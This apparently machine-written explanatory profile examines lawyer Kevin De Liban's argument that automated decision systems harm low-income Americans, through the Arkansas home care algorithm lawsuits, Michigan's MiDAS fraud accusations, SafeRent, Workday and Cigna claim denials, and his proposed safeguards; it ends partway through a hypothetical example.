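# Kevin De Liban on accountability and the present harms of AI systems

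## The Arkansas home care algorithm and the lawsuits against it, 2016 to 2023

Kevin De Liban is an American lawyer who argues that AI already harms poor people, through decisions about their benefits, housing and work, and that hardly anyone answers for the harm. He spent about 12 years at Legal Aid of Arkansas, a nonprofit firm that represents low-income people in civil cases without charge, and rose there from staff attorney to director of advocacy. In November 2024 he launched TechTonic Justice, a nonprofit that takes up the same problem nationally. By "AI" he means any automated system that makes or shapes a decision about a person. That breadth matters here, because his best-known case had nothing to do with chatbots. It concerned a fixed scoring formula, 16 pages long, with which Arkansas decided how many hours of help disabled people would get at home. (He and a colleague, Trevor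 Hawkins, later fought the state over an algorithm for unemployment claims, as they recount in EPIC's *How a Small Legal Aid Team Took on Algorithmic Black Boxing*.)

### Home care and the law around it

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for low-income people. States run it under federal rules and may use it to pay a caregiver who comes to a disabled or elderly person's home. Arkansas's version, ARChoices, serves people whose disabilities are severe enough to qualify them for a nursing home. The caregiver, who may be a relative, helps with getting out of bed, bathing, dressing, eating and using the toilet. ARChoices operates under a federal "waiver", which exempts it from some of the usual Medicaid requirements. Home care also costs less than institutional care. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a client handout from about mid-2017, gives the state's estimates as roughly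 $18,200 a year for an ARChoices beneficiary and $50,100 for someone in an institution.

Before the government cuts a benefit that pays for food or medical care, it must give the recipient notice of what it decided and why, and a chance to contest the decision at a hearing. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) traces this rule to *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 decision in which the US Supreme Court held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, protects people who depend on welfare. Under Medicaid rules, a recipient who appeals in time keeps the old level of benefits until the hearing is over.

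An agency must also go through rulemaking when it adopts a new general policy, which means publishing the proposed rule, waiting at least thirty days and considering the comments the public sends in. Lawyers call this announcement "notice" too, so the two Arkansas suits are easy to confuse. The federal suit of 2016 was about the letters that individual people received, while the state suit of 2017 was about what Arkansas had told the public before it changed the system.

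### From a nurse's judgment to 23 groups

Until 2013 a state nurse visited each applicant, asked about thirty questions and decided how many hours of care the person needed. In practice, people aged 65 and over could get at most 48 hours a week, and younger adults, who had a separate programme, could get at most 56. In 2013 the state gave its nurses a much longer computerized questionnaire, ArPath, but this did not cause the later problems, because nurses still set the hours themselves.

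That change came on 1 January 2016, when Arkansas merged the two programmes into ARChoices and began using software for the final step. Chief Justice Kemp (2017) describes the new procedure in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A nurse asked the beneficiary the 286 ArPath questions. An algorithm then used the answers to place the person in one of 23 tiers, called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), each with a fixed weekly allowance of between 6 and 81 hours. A nurse who thought the result was wrong could not move the person to another tier.

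Only about 60 of the items affected the result. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the important ones included ventilators and intravenous feeding, pressure sores, certain diagnoses (multiple sclerosis, cerebral palsy, quadriplegia, diabetes), treatments such as dialysis, recent symptoms such as fever or weight loss, and how much help the person needed to move in bed, eat and use the toilet. The nurse generally scored the need for help from 0 (independent) to 6 (total dependence). The rules worked like a flowchart, so a small difference at a branching point could put two similar people in very different tiers. For some people, scoring a 3 ("limited assistance") instead of a 4 ("extensive assistance") on one of a handful of items meant dozens fewer hours of care a month. De Liban kept a list of what he called algorithmic absurdities, including the case of an amputee whose assessor had recorded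 that he had no foot problems.

The sorting rules came from interRAI, an international group of health researchers whose president, the University of Michigan professor Brant Fries, had begun developing such tools in the 1980s. Other states also use interRAI tools. KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026) reports that almost 900 Nebraskans have lost funding under one. In Arkansas, interRAI's rules ranked people by need, and the state chose the number of hours for each rank. The state later admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers. Fries defended the method as supported by studies. He said he had advised states to phase in any cuts and leave staff some room to adjust the results, but that Arkansas did not listen.

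Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and cannot use his limbs, held elected office in the small town of Cash. His parents cared for him, and the programme paid for their time. When nurses set his hours, he had 56 a week. In February 2016 the algorithm gave him 32, a 43 percent cut, although his condition had not changed. He appealed at once, which put the cut on hold, but other people's cuts took effect. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 hours to 19 between April and August 2016. She testified that she sat in soiled clothing, developed skin irritation and missed meals because she could not cook for herself.

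Three different statistics in this case are 43 percent: the cut to Ledgerwood's hours, the average cut among the seven people who later sued in state court, and the share of beneficiaries whose hours went up. Brown and colleagues mistakenly give the second as the average for the whole programme. The third comes from a state review in May 2016, which found reductions for 47 percent, increases for 43 percent and no change for the rest. The familiar estimate that 4,000 people faced cuts comes from applying the 47 percent to a programme of somewhat more than 8,000. It may involve some extrapolation, since Davis (2018), in *Judge: End care-hours setup*, a report for the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, describes the 47 percent as a share of those assessed by May 2016.

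The state never supplied figures for the typical cut or increase, so nobody outside it knows how large either was. Legal Aid believed that the most disabled people had lost the most, based on about 100 people who had come to it for help. Most of them had received 40 hours or more under the old system and had lost 20 to 60 percent of their hours. People with large cuts are the most likely to call a lawyer, but the new system's tiers also support Legal Aid's view. Davis reports that by November 2016, one person had qualified for 81 hours, 158 people for 46, and everyone else assessed by then for 37 or fewer. Anyone who used to get 56 hours and did not qualify for 81 therefore lost at least ten.

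State officials defended the change as fairer, saying that nurses' discretion had invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions and that the new assessment was more objective. Beneficiaries replied that the state had produced no evidence of favouritism. The state's defence is plausible, since two nurses could surely have given the same person different hours. But consistency helps only if the formula is right and the software applies it correctly, and the first trial showed that the software applied it incorrectly.

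### The federal suit over notice to individuals

In May 2016 Legal Aid sued in federal court for Ledgerwood and for Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old woman with dementia whose hours the state proposed to cut from 46 to 35. In June a hearing officer restored Ledgerwood's hours, finding that the state had not adequately explained the reduction. That left him without an injury to sue over, so the judge dismissed him from the case. Jacobs's son dropped her own administrative appeal so that the lawsuit could continue, according to Davis's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. In July the judge froze Jacobs's hours until trial but declined to stop the state from using the assessment tool on everyone else, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas's order in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016).

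The trial took three days in late October 2016. During Fries's testimony, De Liban asked whether he could work out a person's correct group by hand from their answers. Fries did so for Jacobs and got a different result from the state's software. After a break, the state's lawyer conceded a mistake and said the state would restore her hours. The software vendor had been running a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes. Fries later told the state in a report that the omission had hurt about 19 percent of beneficiaries, though he would not call it an error, because New York used the same version. The vendor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. The vendor's president accepted that this was the company's error.

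These faults made notice important, because someone who doesn't know which answers led to a cut can't discover that the software misread them. The director of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. De Liban told Axios for *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* in 2026 that the state had not projected the size of the cuts, and that more than a year and a half passed before it had an employee who could explain how the algorithm worked. By his count, 196 people appealed their cuts during one period before the ruling and nine won, most of them Legal Aid clients who argued procedural points.

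On 1 November 2016, Judge D. P. Marshall of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on notice and issued a permanent injunction requiring the state to explain any cut as specifically as was reasonably practicable, with reference to the person's answers, the assigned group and the algorithm. Jacobs lost on "ascertainable standards", the principle that officials must decide benefits by standards a recipient can look up and check. Marshall thought it was enough that the state had handed over the algorithm during the lawsuit, and that the state did not have to give the public a general account of how it worked. He dismissed her complaints about the hearing process but left them open to another suit. Jacobs died a week after the judgment.

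The state then rewrote its letters and went on using the algorithm. Some people whose hours had been restored after the ruling lost them again, although they received a better explanation. A due process case can also challenge the formula itself. Brown and colleagues compare Arkansas with Idaho, where a federal judge found a home care budget formula so unreliable that its results were arbitrary and therefore unconstitutional. Idaho had built its tool on 733 usable records out of 3,512. The Arkansas judgment contains no comparable finding about the state's formula.

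### The state suit over rulemaking

Because the federal judge left the algorithm in place, Legal Aid tried a different argument in state court. In January 2017, Ledgerwood and six other beneficiaries claimed that the RUGs system was invalid because Arkansas had never properly adopted it. Under the state's Administrative Procedure Act, an agency's announcement of a proposed rule must describe the rule's substance or the subjects involved, and a rule is invalid if the agency adopts it without substantially complying with the Act.

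In August 2015 the state issued a 242-page packet that mentioned RUGs inside, but the announcement at the front left out the algorithm. The announcement covered the merger of the two programmes and a rise in a payment rate from $4.19 to $4.50 per quarter hour. In December a division director wrote to beneficiaries that the programme was getting a new name and that "you will continue to receive the same services". The state also did not tell a legislative subcommittee about the new method when it asked the subcommittee to approve the rule.

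Circuit Judge Wendell Griffen issued a temporary order in February 2017 that protected the seven plaintiffs from further reassessments and cuts. The Arkansas Supreme Court unanimously upheld it that November. De Liban often points to this victory, but its scope was narrow. Kemp wrote that the plaintiffs had suffered harm that money could not repair and that they were likely to win their claim about public notice. He expressly went no further into the merits. The opinion would not prevent a state from using an algorithm to set care after giving proper public notice.

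On 14 May 2018, Griffen ruled that the state had given inadequate public notice and barred it from using the algorithm for anyone until it had properly adopted a rule. The Department of Human Services responded with an emergency rule, which state law allows without public comment when there is "imminent peril" to public health, safety or welfare, or when an agency has to comply with federal law. A legislative committee approved the rule, and it took effect on 18 May. Griffen suspended it on 21 May and found the department in contempt of court on 23 May.

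The department argued that Griffen himself had created the emergency. It said that without the algorithm it had no approved way to award hours, so it could neither admit new people nor reassess the 8,800 already enrolled. De Liban answered that the state had created its own emergency, because it could let the nurses decide as they had before 2016. Officials replied that this would breach the federal waiver, which in their view required the algorithm. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) also records this argument.

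The department put a permanent rule through the full process, with public comments and five hearings around the state, and Griffen lifted his ban on 8 October 2018. By then, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, almost 2,400 applications for help had piled up and more than 2,800 enrollees were overdue for their annual assessment. Enrollees whose assessments were late generally kept their existing hours of care, and for many the delay put off a cut, but new applicants had no hours while they waited. The lawsuit's delays seriously harmed these applicants, who were as disabled as De Liban's clients. How much of the blame belongs to the state depends on whether nurses could lawfully have resumed their earlier role, which no court settled.

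In April 2019, the Arkansas Supreme Court threw out the contempt finding by five votes to two. The majority held that Griffen had told the department to adopt a rule properly, that the emergency rule did so, and that a judge could not punish the agency because he disagreed with its stated reasons for an emergency. Kemp dissented, writing that the department had offered no evidence to justify an emergency and had not shown that it ever asked the federal Medicaid agency whether it could use another method. His dissent supports De Liban's side of the dispute. A week before this ruling, in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the court had dismissed the state's appeal against the May 2018 order as moot because the new rule had already replaced the old one.

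De Liban gives a more triumphant account in TechTonic Justice's *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, writing that a court threw the algorithm out and that the legislature then told the state to get rid of it. The court stopped the algorithm for only about five months, because the state had skipped a required step, and let it resume once the state had taken that step. Political pressure ended the use of RUGs. Legal Aid had held workshops across the state, circulated videos of its clients and supplied reporters with material, and Brown and colleagues credit public pressure with leading legislators to force the state to abandon the system. The lawsuits contributed by exposing the errors and obliging the state to hold hearings at which people could object. Arkansas changed to a different method in January 2019.

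### The replacement system and the 2023 settlement

The replacement also used an algorithm. Under the Arkansas Independent Assessment, a nurse employed by the contractor Optum asks the questions, software sorts the answers into tiers that determine eligibility, and the department draws up a care plan that sets the hours. In a second account for TechTonic Justice, De Liban describes the new system as technically simpler but harsher in one way, because it classed 30 percent of those on the programme as ineligible for any care, whereas the old system had cut people's hours.

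The lawsuits that followed in 2019 and 2020 were mainly about what happened after someone appealed. Ginger Elder had been getting about 30 hours of care a week when the new assessment found her ineligible. She appealed in time, but the state still stopped her care for two months. Jacquelyn Dearmore's care fell from 143 hours a month to 103 and Benjamin Taylor's from 137 to under 87, though both had asked in writing to keep their hours during the appeal. The three plaintiffs alleged, as set out in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), that the department's computers carried out every cut by the tenth day after the letter went out unless staff in several offices each entered information by hand to stop it. That took at least three working days, and for almost two years the division that ran the programme had nobody assigned to check for timely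 appeals. If the allegation is right, these plaintiffs lost care during their appeals because of an ordinary default in the benefits system, rather than the scoring formula.

This time Legal Aid sought money for the harm done, as well as a change of practice. States are generally immune from such claims, but individual officials have only "qualified immunity", which does not protect them if they violated a clearly established constitutional right. The right to keep benefits during an appeal was long established, and Legal Aid had warned the department at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019 that it was violating this right. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit Court* (2022) reports that on 9 December 2022 all three judges of a federal appeals panel agreed that the officials could be personally liable. The ruling let the suit go forward but did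 not find that the officials had done what the plaintiffs alleged, and those allegations never went to trial.

The state settled in 2023 for $460,000, which covered compensation for the three clients and Legal Aid's fees and costs. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements*, the department also had to fix its appeal procedures, train its staff, rewrite its letters again, give people longer to appeal without losing care, and report regularly to Legal Aid. Those changes applied to all of the roughly 11,000 people then enrolled, but only the three who had sued received compensation. They planned to spend it on beds that were easier to get in and out of, working wheelchairs and adapted vehicles.

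## The argument that AI harms poor people now

De Liban came to see the Arkansas case as one instance of a much wider problem. He made the general argument in *Inescapable AI*, a TechTonic Justice report from November 2024. In early 2025 he condensed it into an article for Inequality.org, *AI Means 'Oh No' for Low-Income Americans*, and that June he defended it in *AI FAILURE*, a CXOTalk interview for an audience of business and technology people. His main claim is that AI decides at least one basic part of life for essentially every low-income person in the United States. *Inescapable AI* puts their number at 92 million, counting everyone with an income below twice the federal poverty line.

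### What the 92 million figure counts

The report breaks the figure down by field. It counts 73 million low-income people in Medicaid, 42 million in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, the federal food benefit), 39.8 million in housing and 32.4 million low-wage workers. The last number combines 24.4 million people whose employers use AI to hire, monitor or evaluate workers with 8 million full-time gig workers whose pay AI sets. Other counts are far smaller, such as the 72,000 children whom child welfare agencies score for their risk of neglect. The four largest add up to about 187 million, twice the headline total, because many people belong to several groups.

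These are counts of people exposed to AI, meaning people who have to go through a process in which AI plays some part. In Medicaid, that could be the eligibility check, the assessment for home care, or prior authorization, in which an insurer decides before a treatment whether it will pay. The Medicaid and SNAP counts are about as large as the programmes themselves, so they include people whose applications went through without trouble as well as people who lost their care. The count for Social Security disability benefits also includes planned uses of AI. After each number, the report's key findings list harms that happen "as a result", but not how many people suffered them.

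De Liban's executive summary concedes that the decisions "may not be universally negative". Others who repeat the figure tend to drop that qualification. The National Health Law Program's *Big Government Republican Bill Keeps States from Reining in Bad AI*, for example, describes the 92 million as "impacted" by AI-driven decisions. De Liban's own phrase, "decided by AI", also overstates the role of software that only checks a form or flags a file for staff. The figure is decent evidence that poor Americans can hardly avoid automated systems, but it doesn't show how often those systems harm them.

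His broad definition of AI raises the total further. Matt O'Shaughnessy describes the usual objection to such definitions in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (2022). A New York City task force on automated decisions stalled over its scope, and one agency complained that the proposed definition was so broad it might cover very simple tools. But people who work on public benefits often define the subject as De Liban does. *Equitable AI in Government* (2025) includes systems that apply predefined rules, and Machledt and Edwards (2023), in *Principles for Fairer, More Responsive Automated Decision-Making Systems*, include simple checks of eligibility against existing data.

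De Liban defines AI broadly because much of the software in government services is old and still does serious harm. He expects newer models to make the same decisions as long as agencies use them for the same purposes and answer to nobody. This seems right from the point of view of someone who has just lost their care. But a total that covers both fixed formulas and language models can't show whether recent advances in AI have made poor people's lives worse.

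### Scale, opacity and the look of objectivity

In the Inequality.org article, De Liban accepts that human decision-makers are sometimes mistaken or biased. But he argues that a landlord, supervisor or caseworker makes decisions about a few hundred people at most, while a coding error or a cruel policy built into software affects thousands or millions at a time.

Governments could harm masses of people before they had computers by changing a rule. But the report argues that senior officials who wanted to do this generally had to go through a formal process with at least some outside scrutiny, while AI lets them and lower-ranking staff act on the same scale informally. Arkansas fits this argument well because the state's public announcement left out the algorithm. The report's largest example, a Texas Medicaid enrolment system, fits less well. It exposed 4 million people to the "potential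 loss" of health insurance, but the number who lost it may be much smaller.

Scale also allows a central error to be found once and corrected for everyone, an advantage De Liban doesn't discuss. One hand calculation in the Arkansas trial exposed a fault that had hurt about 19 percent of beneficiaries. If hundreds of nurses had each made their own mistakes, no single discovery could have helped so many people.

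De Liban also complains that people often can't examine these systems. Agencies and businesses frequently have no duty to disclose that they use AI, let alone how it works. In the interview he distinguishes how a formula turns inputs into results from why its designers chose those inputs, such as why a question covers the past three days instead of five. Someone who knows only how the formula works can catch a miscalculation, but needs to know the designers' reasons to argue that the formula itself is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists describes a similar problem in Medicaid plans run by private insurers, where patients, clinicians and regulators often cannot see why a system made a decision or whether a human meaningfully reviewed it.

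He also argues that AI lends a "cloak of rationality" to policies that are hostile to poor people, so that a benefit cut looks like an objective finding about need. The best evidence for this is Upturn's *Calculated Need* (2025), a study of the algorithms five states use to decide who qualifies for Medicaid home care. A Tech Policy Press article on the research reports that the algorithms gave significantly different results for the same person, although all five states were applying the same federal requirement. One of Nebraska's consultants called the idea that eligibility is clear-cut "a myth", and minutes of meetings show the consultants offering to adjust the state's algorithm so that fewer current enrollees would qualify.

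A state that can choose how many people will qualify for a programme shouldn't present the result as a neutral measurement. Every programme does need a cutoff, and it isn't improper for consultants to show a state its options.

De Liban also claims that an unbiased system can do great harm if its purpose is to cut benefits. A formula could treat everyone with the same needs identically and still give them all too little care. Part of his argument is therefore about policy, and would apply even if clerks worked through the same rules on paper.

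Machledt and Edwards are also wary of these systems, but write that at their best the systems help people get services. De Liban agrees in principle. He says that governments usually know people's income and assets already, and that a system that used this information to enrol people accurately would do more good than a hundred legal aid lawyers. But he says large vendors have tried to do this and repeatedly failed, which he blames on a lack of accountability.

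### Benefits: Michigan's fraud accusations and the pandemic identity checks

Michigan is De Liban's main example after Arkansas. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The state hoped to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan (2024). MiDAS also reviewed six years of older claims. Bridge Michigan reports that the state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that it had automatically imposed large fines and penalties. Jason Doss, a Detroit-area worker who said the accusation against him was false, told Bridge Magazine that the deductions from his pay were "like being robbed", and a woman in the same article declared bankruptcy.

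The usual figure for the error rate, 93 percent, comes from an initial state review and applied to findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The state's complete review found a rate of 85 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). That review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people. De Liban writes that Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people, but the AI Incident Database gives 40,000 as the total the computer accused, rightly or wrongly, so the number of false accusations may be somewhat lower, though at either error rate the great majority of the accused were innocent.

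The case illustrates the system's opacity as well as its scale. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. De Liban's statement that most of the harm came within months of the system's launch is harder to confirm, because the accusations continued for 22 months, until August 2015.

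Compensation came slowly. The United Auto Workers union, the Sugar Law Center and several accused people settled one lawsuit with the state in early 2017, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017), and that August the agency announced $20.8 million in refunds. In a separate class action begun in 2015, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the plaintiffs were entitled to money for what they had gone through, and the state agreed to pay $20 million (Michigan Public, 2022). A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, ending the case.

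Only people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015 could claim. The lawyers listed about 8,100 such people, roughly a fifth of those accused. Their average share would be less than $2,500 before legal fees.

De Liban's other example from unemployment insurance comes from his own clients. During the pandemic, states ran claims through identity-checking algorithms that treated an address shared with another claimant as a warning sign. De Liban says the check ignored apartment numbers, so two strangers in the same building could both be flagged. They then had to prove who they were to an agency without enough staff to process the proof. He calls the rule "junk" that somebody invented. Many claims from one address can be a real sign of fraud, but this check would also flag honest tenants in large buildings.

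He says that millions of people had their benefits stopped or delayed, though he gives no source in the interview. Michigan's auditor did find that in December 2022 the state had not paid the claims in nearly 80 percent of about 800,000 open fraud investigations, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a think tank's news site. Some of those claims were presumably fraudulent, and not all of the investigations began with an identity check.

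### Housing and jobs: SafeRent and Workday

De Liban's housing count is based on landlords' use of background screening. One lawsuit relevant to his claim about screening is *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, a federal case in Massachusetts. SafeRent sold landlords a score for each rental applicant. The plaintiffs sued on behalf of Black and Hispanic renters with housing vouchers, which are public subsidies that pay much of the rent. They alleged that SafeRent based the score on credit history and ignored the voucher, even though the voucher made the landlord much more likely to receive the rent. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the score discriminated. The company also agreed to limit its scoring of voucher holders for five years, and those limits still apply in late 2026.

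De Liban says in the interview that hiring at most big companies is "riddled with AI", from résumé screening to video interviews, and that all of it serves the employer. *Mobley v. Workday*, now before a federal court in California, is a good test of this claim because it concerns a single supplier with more than 11,500 client organisations. Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* that the plaintiff alleges Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him.

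In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join his age discrimination claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she said the critical issue was whether Workday's system had a disparate impact on applicants over 40. A practice has a disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that the legal standard at this stage is low, so the order was not a finding of bias.

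More than 15,000 people have joined since then. In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California's anti-discrimination law proceed, and in July she refused Workday an early appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The plaintiffs now also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability.

Workday responded on 10 November 2026 by asking Lin to refuse those classes and break up the existing age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that its customers make the hiring decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. Employers have to switch the features on, and by Workday's count, 112 of the roughly 600 employers covered by the plaintiffs' declarations had done so. Applicants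 reported the same rejections and lack of replies from the rest. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and would not give an opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

If Workday's numbers are right, most of these employers used its platform without the AI features at issue, which shows that exposure counts can be too high. The dispute also lends some support to De Liban's complaint about opacity, because more than three years into the lawsuit the two sides are still arguing about which applicants the software scored, and an ordinary job seeker would have no way to find out.

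### Health insurance: denials at 1.2 seconds each

In the CXOTalk interview, De Liban cited a health insurer as an example of how human oversight of AI can exist in name only. He said its doctor "was approving something like 60 prior authorization requests a minute". He didn't name the insurer, but his description closely matches an investigation of Cigna by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, though he got some details wrong. Cigna's doctors were denying claims, not approving them, and the claims were for care that patients had already received. They rejected more than 300,000 of these claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 50 a minute. For prior authorizations, Cigna's internal dashboards listed a handling time of four minutes, according to a follow-up article reposted by PNHP.

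The difference matters to patients. A refused bill costs them money, but a refused authorization can keep them from being treated at all. De Liban's main point holds despite the correction. Cigna listed the tests it would accept for each diagnosis, its computer picked out the claims that did not match, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds. Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete", and told Becker's that the system speeds up payment for routine, low-cost screenings (*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*).

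The investigation also illustrates his claim about purpose well. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. It estimated that adding the test to the list would let it deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and it went ahead. Nobody read the patient's file before or after the change, but Cigna now automatically denied some claims instead of paying them all.

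Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's creation, says everyone stands to gain when insurers refuse to pay for unneeded care. Some of those tests were probably unnecessary, but others were needed. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test, and seven months after the test an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal.

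### The comparison with human decision-makers

De Liban's argument depends on contrasting algorithms with human caseworkers, but neither his article nor his interview compares their error rates. Michigan's 93 percent error rate is some evidence that people do better, because it applied to cases where no human had reviewed the computer's findings. But it doesn't show how accurate the state's investigators were before MiDAS.

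People can also fail on a large scale, as debt collection in American courts shows. Defendants respond to only 6 percent of the debt collection cases filed in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). When a defendant does not respond, the court can grant the creditor a default judgment, and because courts have too many cases to check each one rigorously, they are more likely to grant judgments they should have refused. This weakens De Liban's claim that human error stays within one person's reach, because overworked staff under the same pressure can together make the same mistake thousands of times. The paper recommends AI to assist expert human reviewers, but warns that debt buyers may use AI to file even more cases.

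De Liban would probably accept that kind of tool. He told CXOTalk that technology could support human decisions instead of making them with "cursory human oversight". When his interviewer suggested that he wanted to turn back the clock, he asked why a nurse could no longer decide how much home care a disabled person needs. He said a nurse's judgment may be imprecise, but nurses know what to look at, while the Arkansas algorithm ignored whether people could bathe or prepare meals on their own.

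This reply is strong in Arkansas, where nurses did the job until the state took it away from them, but weaker where an agency has too few staff. In 2027, Medicaid and SNAP will bring in stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks, and Axios reports that states are already handing some of this work to AI. De Liban told Axios that he sympathises with governments that want to be more efficient, but that officials should either vet the technology properly or use simpler methods. In an understaffed benefits office, the simpler method may be a clerk with a few minutes for each file, and his argument about scale doesn't show whether that clerk would wrongly turn away fewer people than the software.

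## What De Liban asks of law and government

De Liban thinks benefits software keeps failing because the people who build, buy and run it have little to lose when it does. Voters, competitors and courts ought to make them careful, but he argues that all three put little pressure on them when the people harmed are poor.

### Voters, competitors and courts

De Liban says officials rarely lose a job or an election for hurting poor people, and elected politicians often protect the agency heads who carry out their plans. *AI Means ‘Oh No’ for Low-Income Americans* cites the governors of Texas and Florida, who in his account faced no political consequences over failing Medicaid and unemployment systems. He doesn't think poor people are passive, but says they need a whole movement to get attention that others can get with a phone call. Arkansas is a partial counterexample, since public pressure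 ended the first home care formula there, but only after Legal Aid had campaigned across the state.

Vendors don't lose business for their failures either. Few companies are large enough to build a state's eligibility system, so a dissatisfied state has few alternatives. De Liban writes that one developer, which he doesn't name, has won $6 billion in Medicaid contracts even though its systems failed in similar ways in several states. A large data broker kept winning federal contracts after a security breach exposed the personal information of nearly 150 million Americans. More basically, the customer is the agency, landlord or employer, so the people the software turns away can't switch to another vendor.

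De Liban's third disappointment is the courts. Without laws written for AI, lawyers have to rely on older claims about discrimination or inadequate notice. They can usually bring these claims only after the harm, and the cases often end in an injunction without damages. Lawsuits are also expensive, and legal aid can't represent everyone who needs it. Past cases mostly support his view. Arkansas's 2023 settlement compensated three people, and only about a fifth of the people Michigan accused of fraud could claim from its $20 million settlement.

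Courts sometimes act early. On 29 October 2026 a federal judge in Boston, Richard Stearns, blocked new federal requirements for chronically ill people seeking an exemption from Medicaid's coming work rules, two months before most states had to start applying them. But the plaintiffs were 25 states and the District of Columbia, according to AP's *Judge blocks Trump administration's Medicaid rule forcing sick recipients to prove frailty* (2026). They have their own lawyers and follow federal guidance closely. Someone on Medicaid who has never heard of the formula that will decide their care can't sue to block it in advance.

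### Oaths and ethics teams

During the CXOTalk interview, a viewer who is an enterprise architect asked why IT professionals have no Hippocratic oath. De Liban replied that doctors' oaths and lawyers' professional duties don't prevent abuses. Some programmers will build whatever pays best, and a person who breaks an oath may suffer nothing worse than a bad conscience. He wants consequences that don't depend on conscience. Medicine is a decent model for this, because doctors also face licensing boards and malpractice suits.

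He is kinder about people who work on ethics inside technology companies, many of whom he says share his values, but he complains that their employers overrule them once ethics becomes expensive. He recalled Google firing what he thought was its whole ethical AI team over a research paper, and Twitter disbanding its team after a change of owner. In fact, Google parted with the team's two leaders but kept the team. He suspects companies tolerate such teams partly because they are good publicity.

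De Liban also tells businesses that regulation would help them. Careful testing costs money, and a company that skips it can undercut one that doesn't. If people could sue the careless company for serious sums, the careful one would have an advantage. This seems right in principle, although the liability would have to be large to worry a vendor with billions in contracts.

### The test of legitimate use and the safeguards

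De Liban set out his demands most fully when another viewer, Preeti Narayanan, asked what guardrails people who build AI for businesses should adopt. He would first ask whether AI is a legitimate way to make the decision. He suggested that using it to deny home care to disabled people might not be legitimate, and that in that case a developer should refuse the work whatever the fee. The *Resources* page of his organisation, TechTonic Justice, offers public agencies and nonprofits a guide to deciding whether to use AI, with the warning that it "often isn't the right fit".

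If the use is legitimate, he asks for the following:

- The developer discloses how the system works, including details it would normally protect as trade secrets.
- The people who will be subject to it have a real say, with enough power to stop the project or change its design.
- The developer forecasts the harms, writes the forecast down and makes it public.
- The system starts small and expands in short phases, so that a fault reaches few people.
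- After about three months, someone compares the actual effects with the forecast.
- If they differ, an automatic off switch or some other mechanism corrects the problem.
- Legislation gives the people who are hurt rights that they can enforce.

A company could adopt everything except the last item voluntarily, but De Liban expects the list to work only in combination with legislation.

The weakest part is the opening test, because he offers no rule for deciding what is legitimate. He acknowledges "a lot of gray areas". His examples suggest that purpose matters most, so agencies could use software to enroll people but not to turn them away. But a formula that sets home care hours can raise some people's hours and cut others', as Arkansas's did. He also wants the test to account for AI's use of water and energy and for bias that developers can't remove. Two conscientious agencies could weigh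 all this and reach opposite answers. He doesn't say who should apply the test, and if the agency that wants the software does, the result is another form of self-regulation.

### An imagined state automates home care

To see how the list might work in practice, suppose a state has 12,000 people in its home care programme and officials want software to set their hours of care.

De Liban would ask the officials why they want a formula. If they want to save money, he would probably tell them to stop. If the problem is that nurses in different counties give very different hours to people with the same needs, he would still ask whether better training could fix it, or software that only flags unusual decisions for a second nurse to check. Suppose the officials convince a panel of recipients that can reject the formula that it is worth trying. They publish it, with a reason for every question.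 Then, before anyone's care changes, they run it on last year's assessments and forecast that 10 percent of people will lose an average of 4 hours a week.

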